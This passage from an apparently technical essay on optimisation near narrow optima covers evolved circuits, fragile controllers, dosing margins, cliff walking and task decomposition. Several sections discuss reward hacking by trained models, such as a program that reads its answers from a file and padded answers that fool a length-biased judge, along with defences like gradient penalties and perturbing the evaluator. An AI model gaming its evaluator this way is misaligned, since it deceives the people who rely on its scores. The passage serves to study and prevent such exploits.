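Smoothing can also fail against a sharp exploit. Another participant imagined 1,000 noisy copies of a model, of which one finds an exploit worth 100 and the rest score 1. After the usual rescaling of scores, the exploit gets a weight of about 32 and each other copy about −0.03, so the update goes almost entirely towards the exploit. Capping the scores before rescaling helps if the ordinary scores vary. If their standard deviation is 0.5, a cap at 2 reduces the exploit's weight from 31 to 2.

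The sceptical commenter proposed measuring the reward around hacked solutions and comparing it with the reward elsewhere. A fair test would compare two models trained from the same starting point, one honest and one hacked, with equal proxy rewards. Scoring noisy copies of each, as for a retention curve, would show which loses its score faster. If the honest model kept 95% of its score at the planned σ and the hacked one kept 60%, smoothing would favour the honest model even against an exploit that scored one and a half times as much. If both kept 95%, smoothing would make no difference.

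Nobody appears to have published this comparison between a finished exploit and an honest solution with the same score. Ackermann and colleagues came closest when they made 32 noisy copies of each checkpoint, but they did this to follow the course of a training run. Hoy and colleagues moved models' weights only on honest tasks. They still found a steep drop just beyond the GRPO solution, so steepness in one direction doesn't by itself identify a hack.

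### When the guard is worth using

The gradient penalty is worth trying when the evaluator is a reward model or a language-model judge and no exact check is available. In the GSM8K experiments, it recovered much of the accuracy lost to a weak judge, with little extra computation. If an exact check exists, it should be adopted first. The penalty may still make training more stable, but it has fewer exploits to prevent.

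It also needs an independent measure of the true reward, such as a few hundred answers checked by a person or a stronger evaluator, partly because γ needs tuning. In a side experiment on summarisation, with one run per setting, Ackermann and colleagues' results rose from 48.7% to 58.4% as γ went from 0.0003 to 0.001, then fell to 47.6% at 0.01. If these are win rates like the others, even the best is below the 62.2% that the same model achieved with an ordinary KL penalty. The independent measure would also reveal an exploit in a flat region, which can't be detected from the gradient.

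Anyone with a hacked model from an earlier run can compare noisy copies of it with noisy copies of an honest model before training again. If the hacked model's score drops sooner, smoothing at that noise scale is likely to help. If it doesn't, varying the judge or repairing the score is a better use of time.

For exact tasks, the preference for flatness should apply to the model's weights. If the optimiser perturbs the program or the controller settings directly, concern about exploits does not justify raising the noise scale above σ*, the point at which a broader competing solution overtakes the correct one.

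Evolution strategies are harder to recommend for this purpose alone. The evidence that they guard against hacking comes from one small experiment, and Abdi, Gupta and colleagues found in *Evolutionary Strategies at Scale lead to Catastrophic Forgetting* that these methods can make a model lose skills it already had. A team that already trains with GRPO can add a gradient penalty without changing its search method, and can compare runs with and without the penalty on the same prompts to see whether true accuracy improves.

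## Choosing what to perturb: the solution or the evaluator

Random edits can't separate Fung's sorting function from the cheat that reads its answers from a file. Renaming the file can, because the cheat's score drops to 0 while Fung's function still scores 1. Random edits perturb the solution. Renaming the file instead perturbs the evaluator, or more exactly the conditions in which it assigns the score. Held-out tests, a second proof checker and an ensemble of reward models are other ways to perturb the evaluator.

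### Four combinations

| | Score survives a change of evaluator | Score drops after a change of evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Score survives small changes to the solution | Robust correct solution, such as a tile recipe that tolerates an uneven kiln | Padded answer, if the new judge doesn't favour length |
| Score drops after small changes to the solution | Correct proof | Brittle exploit, such as the program that reads the answer file |

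A proof's validity doesn't depend on which program checks it, so a correct proof passes any checker that accepts every valid proof in its language. But changing one line of the proof usually makes it invalid, and a sound checker, which never accepts an invalid proof, will then reject it.

A judge that favours long answers will overrate a padded one. Replacing a sentence in the answer hardly changes its length, so the score stays high. Switching to another judge lowers the score only if the new judge doesn't share the bias. If every available judge favours length, the padded answer will keep its high score under both kinds of perturbation, just as a robust correct solution would.

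Both correct solutions are in the left-hand column and both exploits are in the right. The rows instead separate wide solutions from narrow ones. Perturbing the evaluator is therefore the better way to remove exploits from a narrow task. Perturbing the solution makes sense when the solution will vary in use, as doses and tiles do.

### Fragile controllers

Control engineers argued about a similar distinction in the late 1990s. A controller measures what a machine or process, called the plant, is doing and sends it corrections. A robust controller keeps the system stable even when the plant differs somewhat from its mathematical model. The plant helps determine a controller's score, so changing it perturbs the evaluator. In *Robust, fragile, or optimal?* (1997), L. H. Keel and S. P. Bhattacharyya took optimal and robust controllers from the literature and reported that minute changes in the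 controllers' own coefficients could make the system unstable.

Their best-known example has the plant

G(s) = (s − 1)/(s² − s − 2)

where s is the variable that engineers use to describe how a system responds over time. The design goal was to let the plant's gain, the strength of its response, rise as far as possible before the system became unstable. The controller allowed the gain to rise to 3.5 times its normal value. But by Keel and Bhattacharyya's measure, its 14 coefficients could tolerate a change of only 0.000021%.

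Moreira and Basilio, in *Fragility problem revisited*, showed that this measure can severely underestimate how much change a controller tolerates. It treats all the coefficients as one vector, finds the smallest change that destabilises the system, and divides the length of that change by the length of the vector. In another of the 1997 examples, a controller for an electromagnetic suspension, the largest coefficient is about 8 × 10¹⁷ and one of the smallest is 1,468. Lowering the small one by about 1,179, or 80%, makes the system unstable. This change is only 1.5 × 10⁻¹³% of the vector's length, so the measure gives that percentage as the tolerance of the whole controller. When Moreira and Basilio instead let every coefficient vary by the same percentage, the controller tolerated 6.58%.

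By this fairer measure, the best-known example tolerated 0.0377%, or 0.14% once a mistake in the original calculation is corrected. Even the corrected tolerance is very narrow, given that an ordinary resistor may be off by 1% or more. Moreira and Basilio blame the design goal, which considered only increases in the plant's gain. With the original controller, the system became unstable if the gain fell by 0.08%.

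The example shows the difference between perturbing the controller and perturbing the plant less clearly than it first seems to. The system's behaviour depends on the plant multiplied by the controller, so lowering the plant's gain by 0.08% has exactly the same effect as lowering all the coefficients in the controller's numerator by 0.08%. Varying the plant in both directions would have exposed much of the fragility without changing the controller.

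Moreira and Basilio recommend a different controller, designed for changes in both directions:

K(s) = (4027s + 4037.5)/(s − 3023)

It tolerates a gain between 0.75 and 1.5 times the normal value, and errors of up to 14.2% in all its coefficients. The second figure is easy to check. The system can be stable only if every coefficient of this polynomial is positive:

(s² − s − 2)(s − 3023) + (s − 1)(4027s + 4037.5) = s³ + 1003s² + 3031.5s + 2008.5

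The coefficient 1003 equals 4027 − 3023 − 1. If the 4027 falls by 14.2% while the 3023 rises by 14.2%, the coefficient drops almost to zero, and a slightly larger error makes it negative. This extra tolerance reduces how far the gain can rise, from 3.5 times its normal value to 1.5 times.

The controller's representation matters too. *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998) presents both sides of the dispute. Mäkilä objected that the problem was already well known, that the examples were poorly chosen, and that changing either the design goal or the implementation would fix the problem. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed with all three points.

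A small polynomial shows why the implementation can make a difference:

(s + 1)³ = s³ + 3s² + 3s + 1

The polynomial (s + 1)³ has all three roots at −1. If a device stores it as s³ + 3s² + 3s + 1, a 0.1% error in the final 1 moves each root by 0.1, or 10%. If the device stores three separate factors, the same error in one of them moves one root by 0.1%. *Fragility and robustness puzzles* (Mäkilä, 1999) discusses this sensitivity of roots in standard representations. *Fragility and robustness* (Paattilammi and Mäkilä, 1999) studies a controller for a paper machine and advises against certain fragile forms even when the design method is good.

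A controller that tolerates changes in the plant may not tolerate errors in its own coefficients. An engineer has to measure both tolerances, varying the coefficients in the form the device will store.

### Circuits that depended on one chip

The clearest cases in which perturbing the evaluator removed an unwanted dependence come from evolved hardware. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a genetic algorithm to configure 100 cells of a reprogrammable chip. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, with no clock and no outside components. The algorithm scored every candidate by running it on the real chip. The task seemed very difficult because each cell responds within 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond. But after about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked without visible faults.

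Only 32 of the cells mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet holding them at a constant value made the circuit worse. Thompson suggests that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

Holding the other 68 cells constant all at once did not affect the circuit, so it tolerated many changes to its own design. It was less tolerant of changes in its surroundings. Moving it to another region of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%, and its output became unsteady at 23.5 °C and 43 °C, outside the temperature range in which it had evolved. Gordon and Bentley add in *On Evolvable Hardware* that the design did not transfer properly to other chips.

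Whether this counts as an exploit depends on the intended goal. If someone needs one circuit on one chip, using that chip's peculiarities is efficient, and Thompson presents it as an advantage. If a manufacturer wants to copy the design onto thousands of chips, the score on a single chip is a flawed proxy.

Thompson proposed evaluating each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. According to Gordon and Bentley, he later continued the evolution on five chips held at the limits of their operating conditions, and some robustness evolved in four cases out of five. In another run, the circuit could also use a 6 MHz clock signal. The resulting circuit did use it, and behaved in a digital simulator exactly as it did on the chip. Digital simulators don't model stray coupling between cells, so the circuit can't have depended on that coupling.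 The clock probably helped, because the earlier circuit had no such reliable way to measure time.

*Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design* (Silva and Floriano, 2009) reports that that run tested each candidate on four chips at once and kept the lowest of the four scores. Suppose one circuit scores 1 on three chips and 0 on the fourth, while another scores 0.7 on all four. The first has the higher average, 0.75 to 0.7, but the second has the higher minimum, 0.7 to 0. Taking the minimum is better than averaging at removing solutions that depend on one condition, but a single faulty chip or unlucky measurement can eliminate a good candidate.

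Varying the conditions doesn't correct an error that is the same in all of them. In the original experiment, the device that measured the output responded slightly differently to the two tones. Circuits that merely copied the input to the output therefore received a small positive score, and the search got stuck on them. Testing on more chips with the same measuring device would not have helped. Thompson solved the problem by recalibrating the score so that copying received zero.

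### Noise where the simulator is unreliable

Simulators cause a similar difficulty, because a solution can exploit details that don't exist in reality. Gordon and Bentley mention circuits evolved in simulation that nobody could build, because they needed impossibly large currents. Adrian Stoica and colleagues dealt with this by testing some candidates in each generation in a simulator and others on real hardware.

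Nick Jakobi, who evolved robot controllers in simulation and then ran them on real robots, gave a more general rule in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997). The designer first decides which features of the simulator correspond to something real that the robot should use, such as the presence of a wall. Everything else is an artefact of the program and should vary so much from trial to trial that no controller can score reliably by depending on it. The real features should vary only a little, so that a controller can still use them but also tolerates small inaccuracies in the model.

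For example, a simulated distance sensor might give a regular pattern of readings in one corner of a room because of how the program rounds numbers. Randomising the rounding makes that pattern useless for navigation. Randomising a wall's position by a centimetre keeps the controller from depending on an exact distance, but if the wall appeared and disappeared at random, the controller would learn to ignore walls. Randomising the simulator's numerical limits would also have helped with the simulated aircraft brakes that got a perfect score through numerical overflow. Varying the largest number the simulator could store would have made the overflow unreliable without changing the physics of braking.

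This kind of noise removes bad solutions without supplying good ones. Gordon and Bentley report an attempt by Julian Miller and Peter Thomson to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers. Each generation, they scored the candidates on a new random selection of the possible inputs. A circuit that worked only on the previous selection would lose its advantage, but evolution still did not find a circuit that worked on every input.

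### Evaluators that ignore decisive changes

Perturbing the evaluator is different from making it smooth. A smooth evaluator gives similar scores to similar solutions, so on a narrow task it scores the correct solution and its near misses about the same. Smoothing only during the search is less risky, because an exact evaluator can still check the final candidates. If the evaluator itself can't distinguish the correct solution from a near miss, no later step that relies on it will recover the correct solution.

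Research on image classifiers has measured this danger. Many defences against adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) train the classifier to keep its answer whenever the image changes by less than a set amount. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a classifier that gives every image the same answer meets this requirement perfectly. They also describe a less extreme case, a classifier that first turns every pixel either black or white. Small changes in brightness then have almost no effect, but an image that a person reads as a 1 can become identical to one they read as a 4.

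In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues made small edits to images of handwritten digits that changed which digit they showed. In one image, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. They asked 40 people to label the altered images and compared their labels with those of several classifiers.

One of these classifiers was mathematically guaranteed to keep giving the original label for at least 87% of the test images, even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 images that an algorithm had altered within this limit, the classifier agreed with the original labels 96% of the time but with the labels people gave the altered images only 63% of the time. On 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The guarantee was correct, but some of the changes it covered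 made the original label wrong.

Other robust classifiers had the same weakness. The algorithm changed images by up to 0.4, and when people read the result as a different digit, an undefended classifier agreed with them 51% of the time. The five robust classifiers agreed between 8% and 27% of the time. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of classifiers to resist changes of different sizes, those trained to resist larger changes agreed with people less often.

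Tramèr and colleagues prove that defining a small change well enough to avoid this is as hard as the original task. If a distance always puts images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits, one can classify any image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Ackermann and colleagues' proposal to measure the distance between answers by meaning has the same problem.

When Tramèr and colleagues also trained the classifiers on irrelevant changes, by slightly rotating and shifting the digits, the classifiers agreed with people more often. The classifiers trained against large pixel changes still did worse than the undefended one, because they were still being trained to ignore changes that mattered.

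### Do reward models notice small errors?

A reward model can fail by reacting to style or by missing a wrong sign. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) designed *RM-Bench* to test for both. It pairs a correct answer with one that contains a subtle error, and presents them in plainer or more elaborate styles. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, leading reward models scored the correct one higher only 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance. Newer reward models do much better on this test, but the result shows that style can outweigh a decisive error.

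The size of the effect matters most when an optimiser produces many near misses. Suppose an error lowers the score by 0.3 on average, while irrelevant differences in wording make scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single near miss then scores higher than a correct answer about 34% of the time. Against 100 near misses, the correct answer scores highest only about 4% of the time. A reward model that is right in two out of three pairwise comparisons can therefore be almost useless for finding one correct proof among a hundred bad ones.

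Training can address both faults together. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trained reward models on pairs of answers. The model had to prefer the better answer when the two differed in a quality that matters, such as factual accuracy, and to treat them as a tie when they differed mainly in irrelevant ways. This improved average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%. Training on ties alone would risk the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues found.

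### A procedure

1. List the changes that should leave the score alone. For a sorting function, these include the order of the tests, the location of the answer file and the machine that runs the program. State a range for each. A digit rotated by five degrees is still the same digit, but a 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9.
2. List the small changes that should alter the score, such as a reversed comparison, a missing condition in a theorem or a wrong unit.
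3. Check the evaluator against both lists before the search begins. Take a few dozen correct solutions, make one harmless change to a copy of each and plant one decisive error in another copy. If the errors don't lower the score by much more than the harmless changes move it, repair the evaluator first.
4. During the search, vary only what is on the first list, and draw new values for each round of evaluation. Give all candidates in a round the same conditions, so that none wins by getting easier ones.
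5. Use the lowest score across conditions if a failure in any of them would be unacceptable, and repeat surprising low scores in case they come from faulty measurement. Otherwise use the average.
6. When a candidate's score drops, find out which condition caused it. A program that fails after the answer file moves has been reading the file. A program that fails on a slower machine may be correct and merely need a longer time limit, in which case the time limit is what needs changing.

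## When to give up a narrow optimum beside a catastrophe

The triple 20 is worth more than any other spot on a dartboard, but it lies between the 1 and the 5. *Darts Analysis* (2025) cites work by Tibshirani, Price and Taylor showing that players with some control should aim at the triple 20 or the triple 19, while inaccurate players should aim at the bullseye. *Maximum Expected Reward Lines If Non Specialist (for darts)* (2024) finds that as a player's throws become more scattered, the best aim sometimes jumps from one part of the board to another. Matching the aim to the player's scatter gains up to 7.5 points a turn over always aiming at the triple 20. The jumps happen for the same reason that a broad peak overtakes a narrow one when the noise is large enough, but the noise here is in the throws, so no choice of optimiser will remove it.

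How far one aims from the danger matters much more with a dose than with a throw, because a bad dose can kill someone, while a bad throw only loses a few points.

### How far from the edge to aim

Imagine a machine whose output rises by 1 for each unit that a setting moves towards an edge. If the setting goes past the edge, the machine breaks, at a cost of K. The operator aims m units short of the edge, and the actual setting misses the aim by a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Compared with landing exactly on the edge, the average cost is

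C(m) = m + K·[1 − Φ(m/σ)]

where Φ is the bell-curve probability from the retention curve, so 1 − Φ(m/σ) is the chance of going over the edge. Moving the aim back costs 1 per unit, and it saves K times the probability density of the error at the edge. The best margin is where the two are equal:

K·exp(−m²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) = 1

Taking logarithms gives

m = σ√(2 ln(K/(σ√(2π))))

The formula counts the gain from moving forward even beyond the edge, which makes almost no difference when K is much larger than σ.

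With K = 100 and σ = 1, the best margin is about 2.7. The table shows what other margins would cost.

| Margin m | Chance of going over | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 |
| 1 | 16% | 16.9 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.3 |
| 2.7 | 0.35% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 4.0 |

Standing 1.3 units too far back loses one extra point, while standing 1.7 units too close loses almost 14, so an operator unsure of σ should err towards standing too far back.

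If better equipment reduces σ to 0.1, the best margin shrinks to about 0.35 and the average loss falls from 3.0 to 0.37. Better precision therefore recovers most of the performance lost to the margin. The size of the disaster matters much less, because K appears only inside a logarithm. Raising K from 100 to 10,000 increases the margin from 2.7 to 4.1.

That last figure depends heavily on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve. If one error in a hundred comes from a curve five times as wide, perhaps because the operator is occasionally tired, the best margin for K = 100 hardly changes, but for K = 10,000 it rises from 4.1 to 10.2. When the loss is very large, rare big errors determine the margin, and a few dozen ordinary measurements will not show how common those errors are.

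The position of the edge is often uncertain too. If its standard deviation is τ, the same formula applies with √(σ² + τ²) in place of σ. With τ = 1, reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 still leaves a margin of 2.7, so after that it is better to spend money on locating the edge.

### Difficult births

Biologists use nearly the same calculation to explain why human births so often go wrong. *Cliff-edge model of obstetric selection in humans* (Mitteroecker, Huttegger and colleagues, 2016) defines D as the size of the newborn minus the size of the mother's pelvic canal. Fitness rises steadily with D, because larger newborns survive better and a narrow pelvis gives the organs more support, but drops to zero once the baby no longer fits. If fitness rises by a tenth of its maximum per standard deviation of D, the population does best when the average is 1.7 standard deviations short of the edge, and 4.5% of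 births still exceed it. The margin formula, with K = 10σ, gives 1.66 standard deviations. The results differ slightly because the biological model counts no gain beyond the edge.

Grossman, an obstetrician, objects in *Are human heads getting larger?* that real births have no such sharp edge. Soft tissue can also obstruct labour, and a mother who pushes for longer is more likely to give birth vaginally, though the baby may be more likely to suffer an injury. This is a good objection to the model's exact percentages but a weaker one to the principle, because a gradual edge, much like an uncertain one, makes the best margin wider.

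The evidence is still indirect. Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023), in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, defend the model but acknowledge that the argument rests on theory rather than direct observation. KLI's *Over the edge* (2026) describes a new study comparing Swiss birth records from 1896–1939 with French ones from 2011–2013, and says the study strongly supports the model. Two of the model's authors took part in the study, and the two groups of mothers differed in many ways besides their access to caesareans.

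### Walking along a cliff

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto devised an exercise in which the noise comes from the learner. In the Farama Foundation's version, *Cliff Walking*, the agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, but stepping onto a cliff square gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves, while the route along the top row takes 17.

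Sutton and Barto compared two learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in square s. In both, the agent explores by moving at random 10% of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. After a move that earns r and leads to square s′, each method adjusts its estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′

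Sarsa: r + Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next

Q-learning values a square as if every later move will be the best available, whereas Sarsa's estimates include the reward lost to random moves. Q-learning learned the route along the edge, and its agent kept falling off during training. Sarsa learned a longer route through the upper part of the grid and earned more reward per attempt.

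When 10% of moves are random and each of the four directions is equally likely, the chance of stepping off the cliff is 2.5% on each of the ten squares beside it. About 22% of crossings along the edge therefore include a fall, and avoiding that risk takes at most four extra moves.

Both methods end up on the edge route if ε, the fraction of moves that are random, shrinks gradually to zero. The average penalty along the edge is about 10 × (ε/4) × 100 = 250ε points. A route one row higher takes two extra moves, at one point each, so the edge becomes the better route once ε falls below roughly 0.8%.

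The better method depends on where the falls happen. In a simulator, falls waste only computing time, so an agent that will later act without random moves should take the edge route. A real robot that learns by walking beside a real cliff should take the safer route that Sarsa learns, at least until it stops exploring. The Farama Foundation's software also has a slippery version, in which some moves go in an unintended direction. These slips continue after training, so if they are common, even an agent that no longer explores should stay back from the edge. Both methods account for slips, because a slip changes the square that the agent reaches.

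### When an average is not cautious enough

Every objective so far has minimised the average loss, so many small reductions can offset an occasional disaster. Other objectives give disasters more weight. A worst-case objective depends only on the largest possible loss. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is less extreme because it averages the losses in the worst x% of cases, for a chosen x.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, define it for investment portfolios. One first picks a level β, usually 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. The value at risk is the smallest amount that the loss stays within with probability β, and CVaR is the average of the losses beyond that amount. At β = 0.95, it is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. One can also calculate it in a single step, as the lowest value that the following expression takes for any α:

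α + (average of max(loss − α, 0)) / (1 − β)

A simplified cliff walk illustrates how these objectives differ. An agent on the edge route loses 13 points 99% of the time and 113 points the other 1%. On the safe route, it always loses 17.

| Objective | Edge route | Safe route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 14 | 17 | Edge |
| CVaR at β = 0.95 | 33 | 17 | Safe |
| Worst case | 113 | 17 | Safe |

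The worst 5% of edge crossings consist of the 1% with a fall and another 4% without, so their average loss is (113 + 4 × 13)/5 = 33. The edge route has the better average but scores worse under both cautious objectives, and under CVaR this is true at any β above 0.75.

Rejecting the edge route because of its CVaR for a single crossing is over-cautious if the walker makes the trip many times and can recover from a fall. Over 1,000 crossings, the edge route loses about 14,000 points in total, with a standard deviation of roughly 315. The worst 5% of these totals average about 14,650, compared with 17,000 for the safe route, so the edge route has the better CVaR over the whole series. Anyone who uses CVaR has to decide whether to apply it to one attempt or to the whole series.

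A worst-case objective can't be used to rank margins for the machine near its edge, because normally distributed errors can be of any size and every margin therefore has the same worst case, a broken machine. The designer first has to limit the size of the errors considered, and that choice then matters more than anything else in the calculation. A limit of 3σ gives a margin of 3, close to the 2.7 that minimises the average cost. A limit of 6σ gives a margin of 6 and doubles the average cost.

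Caution makes more sense when a single fall ends the series, because there are no later crossings to make up for it. But a larger K is often enough to account for this. If a fall adds 1,000 points instead of 100, the average for the edge route rises to 23, and the ordinary average already favours the safe route.

Uncertainty about the probability of a fall is another reason for caution. The edge route has the better average only if falls happen on fewer than 4% of crossings, and it takes about 75 crossings without a fall to show that with 95% confidence. CVaR estimated from a sample doesn't reflect the risk of a fall if the sample contains none. With a true rate of 1%, a sample of 100 crossings contains no falls 37% of the time. The estimated CVaR would then be 13, and the edge route would look better by every measure in the table.

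### Doses between too little and too much

Some drugs have a narrow range of safe and effective doses. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Setting and Implementing Standards for Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs* defines a narrow therapeutic index drug as one for which small differences in dose or blood level may make the treatment fail or cause side effects that threaten life or disable the patient. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, is an example.

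Regulators do not agree on what counts as a narrow therapeutic index. *Narrow Therapeutic Index drugs* quotes a US regulation in which one test is whether the lowest toxic blood level is less than twice the lowest effective level. But Jiang, in *Understanding Generic Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, lists the epilepsy drug phenytoin as narrow with an estimated ratio of 2.7. Lamotrigine, another epilepsy drug, has a ratio of 10 and is not listed as narrow. At the time of Jiang's presentation, the European and Japanese regulators had no definition.

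For tacrolimus, which keeps the body from rejecting a transplanted organ, Jiang gives a ratio of about 2. If the lowest effective level is 1, the range runs from 1 to 2. Levels vary by percentages, so their logarithms are easier to work with. On a log scale, the range is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 wide, and its midpoint is at a level of √2, or about 1.41.

Jiang also reports that exposure to tacrolimus varies by 21.9% when the same person takes the same dose again, a σ of about 0.22 on the logarithmic scale. Patients also differ from one another. This illustration assumes that those differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 and that a patient's blood level is proportional to the dose. A doctor who measures the level can then adjust the dose to aim at the middle of the range.

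| Basis for the dose | Total σ | Levels outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Same dose for everyone | 0.55 | 53% |
| One blood measurement | 0.31 | 27% |
| Average of four measurements | 0.25 | 16% |
| Patient's true average | 0.22 | 12% |

Monitoring narrows σ by removing the differences between patients, but even with perfect knowledge of a patient's average, the variation within that patient would leave 12% of levels outside the range. If that variation were twice as large, the share would be 43%. These figures are illustrations rather than clinical predictions, since the 0.5 is invented and harm does not begin exactly at the limits. The FDA lists low within-patient variation as a typical feature of narrow therapeutic index drugs, possibly because doctors could hardly use such a drug without it.

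The middle is the best target only if too much and too little are equally harmful. If the harms are K_high and K_low, and the range has width W on the logarithmic scale, the best target lies below the middle by

σ² ln(K_high/K_low) / W

With σ = 0.22 and an overdose three times as harmful as an underdose, the target is about 7% below the middle. With σ = 0.55, it is 38% below the middle and under the lowest effective level. Without monitoring, then, guarding against an overdose would lead to a standard dose too weak for the typical patient.

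Manufacturers can also reduce σ. Jiang describes limits of 95–105% on the drug content of narrow therapeutic index products, instead of the usual 90–110%. Doctors can start with a low dose and raise it slowly, measuring as they go, so they approach the toxic dose from below.

### Which errors belong in the objective

The objective should include the errors that will occur when someone uses the solution, at their real size. If it does, smoothing is the right way to calculate average performance, and that average determines the margin.

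Smoothing with the wrong σ raises the average cost, and in the machine example with K = 100, smoothing too little raises it more than smoothing too much. If the real error is 0.1, an optimiser that smooths with σ = 1 will aim 2.7 units from the edge, and the average cost will be 2.7 instead of 0.37. If the real error is 1, an optimiser that smooths with σ = 0.1 will aim 0.35 units from the edge. The machine will then break 36% of the time, and the average cost will be about 37 instead of 3.

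Patients vary, so the objective used to choose a dose should include that variation. For the fragile controllers of the 1990s, the objective should likewise include errors in the coefficients. Noise that exists only during the search, such as random moves in the cliff walk or the weight noise in evolution strategies, does not belong in the objective once training is over, though it may still be worth using because it helps the search. But if a company will store a model's weights at lower precision, the final model should be able to tolerate the rounding.

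A proof is copied exactly, so its σ in use is zero, and the formula's margin approaches zero as σ does. A theorem with a slightly weaker conclusion may be easier to prove, but a valid proof of it is no safer to copy than a valid proof of the stronger theorem.

A proof can also be checked before anyone relies on it, so K, the loss from a bad attempt, is the cost of making and checking it rather than the harm from a false theorem. If one attempt in 50 succeeds and each costs $2, a valid proof costs $100 on average, and the failed attempts are discarded. A margin gains nothing here, and the money is better spent on more attempts or a stricter checker.

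A program that is copied exactly can still do serious damage if it contains a mistake. For example, a program meant to delete old customer records will run exactly as written, but it will delete the new ones if one comparison is reversed. If the programmer first runs it on a copy of the database, the mistake causes a failed test instead of the loss of real records, and the programmer can then keep the exact program.

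## Breaking a narrow target into steps that can be checked

Running a program on a copy of the database makes a near miss harmless, but it doesn't help find the correct program. The search usually gets much shorter if someone can split the target into parts and check each separately.

### Why splitting helps

Suppose a lock opens with a code of 20 binary digits. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible codes, so random guessing takes about a million tries on average. Now suppose the code has four parts of five digits each, and the lock clicks when a part is right. Each part takes 2⁵ = 32 tries on average, so the whole code takes about 128. For b digits in n equal parts, the average is

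n × 2^(b/n)

The parts should be about equally hard. Splitting off a single digit leaves a part of 19 digits, which still takes 524,288 tries.

Splitting a target works only if the evaluator can confirm each part without the others. A lock that opens only for the full code stays shut whether three parts of the code are correct or none are. Correct parts must also combine into a correct whole, which can fail when settings compensate for each other. If two settings must add up to 1, 0.3 works with 0.7 and 0.6 works with 0.4, but 0.3 doesn't work with 0.4.

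The checks on the parts can be imperfect if there is a reliable check at the end. Suppose the lock also clicks for 1% of wrong parts. A part that produces a click is then correct 76% of the time, and all four parts are correct only 34% of the time. But if the guesser starts again whenever the full code fails to open the lock, they still need only about 290 tries on average.

Splitting the task also helps a correct answer keep the highest score after smoothing. If noise flips each digit with a probability of 5%, the full 20-digit code stays correct 36% of the time and a five-digit part stays correct 77% of the time. A wrong answer that reliably earns half marks would therefore beat the full code's smoothed score, but not the smoothed score of a part marked on its own.

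### Evolution with learning

An organism can also find out whether part of a code is right by guessing the rest. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated organisms whose neural networks had 20 possible connections and only one useful wiring. Each connection had its own gene. A 1 made the connection, a 0 left it out, and a question mark let the organism try both during its life. According to *How to Shift Bias*, the population had 1,000 organisms, each with up to 1,000 random guesses at its question marks, and the genes started as 25% ones, 25% zeros and 50% question marks.

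The useful wiring had all 20 connections, so an organism with even one 0 could never find it and had a fitness of 1. An organism that found it had a fitness of

1 + 19 × (fraction of its guesses left over)

If all the other genes are correct, the average fitness works out as follows.

| Question marks | Average fitness with learning | Fitness without learning |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 1 |
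| 5 | 19.4 | 1 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 |

Learning made fitness rise gradually around the single correct solution, so evolution could approach it in steps, even though organisms did not pass on what they had learned. Average fitness reached about 11.6 after 50 generations. Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem.

*Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) questioned how much learning had contributed. A population of 1,000 organisms with 1,000 guesses each can make a million guesses per generation, about as many as there are possible wirings. Even without learning, the correct set of genes took over the population in 14 of 100 runs when each gene started as a 1 or a 0 with equal probability. An organism with the correct set leaves slightly more than one correct descendant on average,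 so the set can spread even though mating tends to break it up, as Hinton and Nowlan had argued.

Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, then partly defended it. They ran the original version until every organism had the same genes. All 20 genes ended up correct in 16.7% of runs with learning, and in an estimated one run in ten million without it. That comparison disadvantages evolution without learning, because a question mark is useless to an organism that can't learn, and only a quarter of the genes started out correct. When half of them start out correct, Santos and colleagues put the figure without learning at 17.2%. On the other hand, the measure counts a population with one remaining question mark as a failure, although its organisms find the wiring almost at once. The slope in the table is real, but if an optimiser creates a slope by making extra guesses,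 those guesses should count towards the total amount of search.

### Parity, a target with almost no slope

Gradient-based training works if the gradient depends on the correct answer. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) showed that the gradient hardly depends on it when the task is parity. The input is a string of d random bits, and the output is +1 if a secret subset of positions contains an even number of ones and −1 if it contains an odd number. A prediction based on a subset that is wrong by even one position is correct exactly half the time, which is no better than random guessing.

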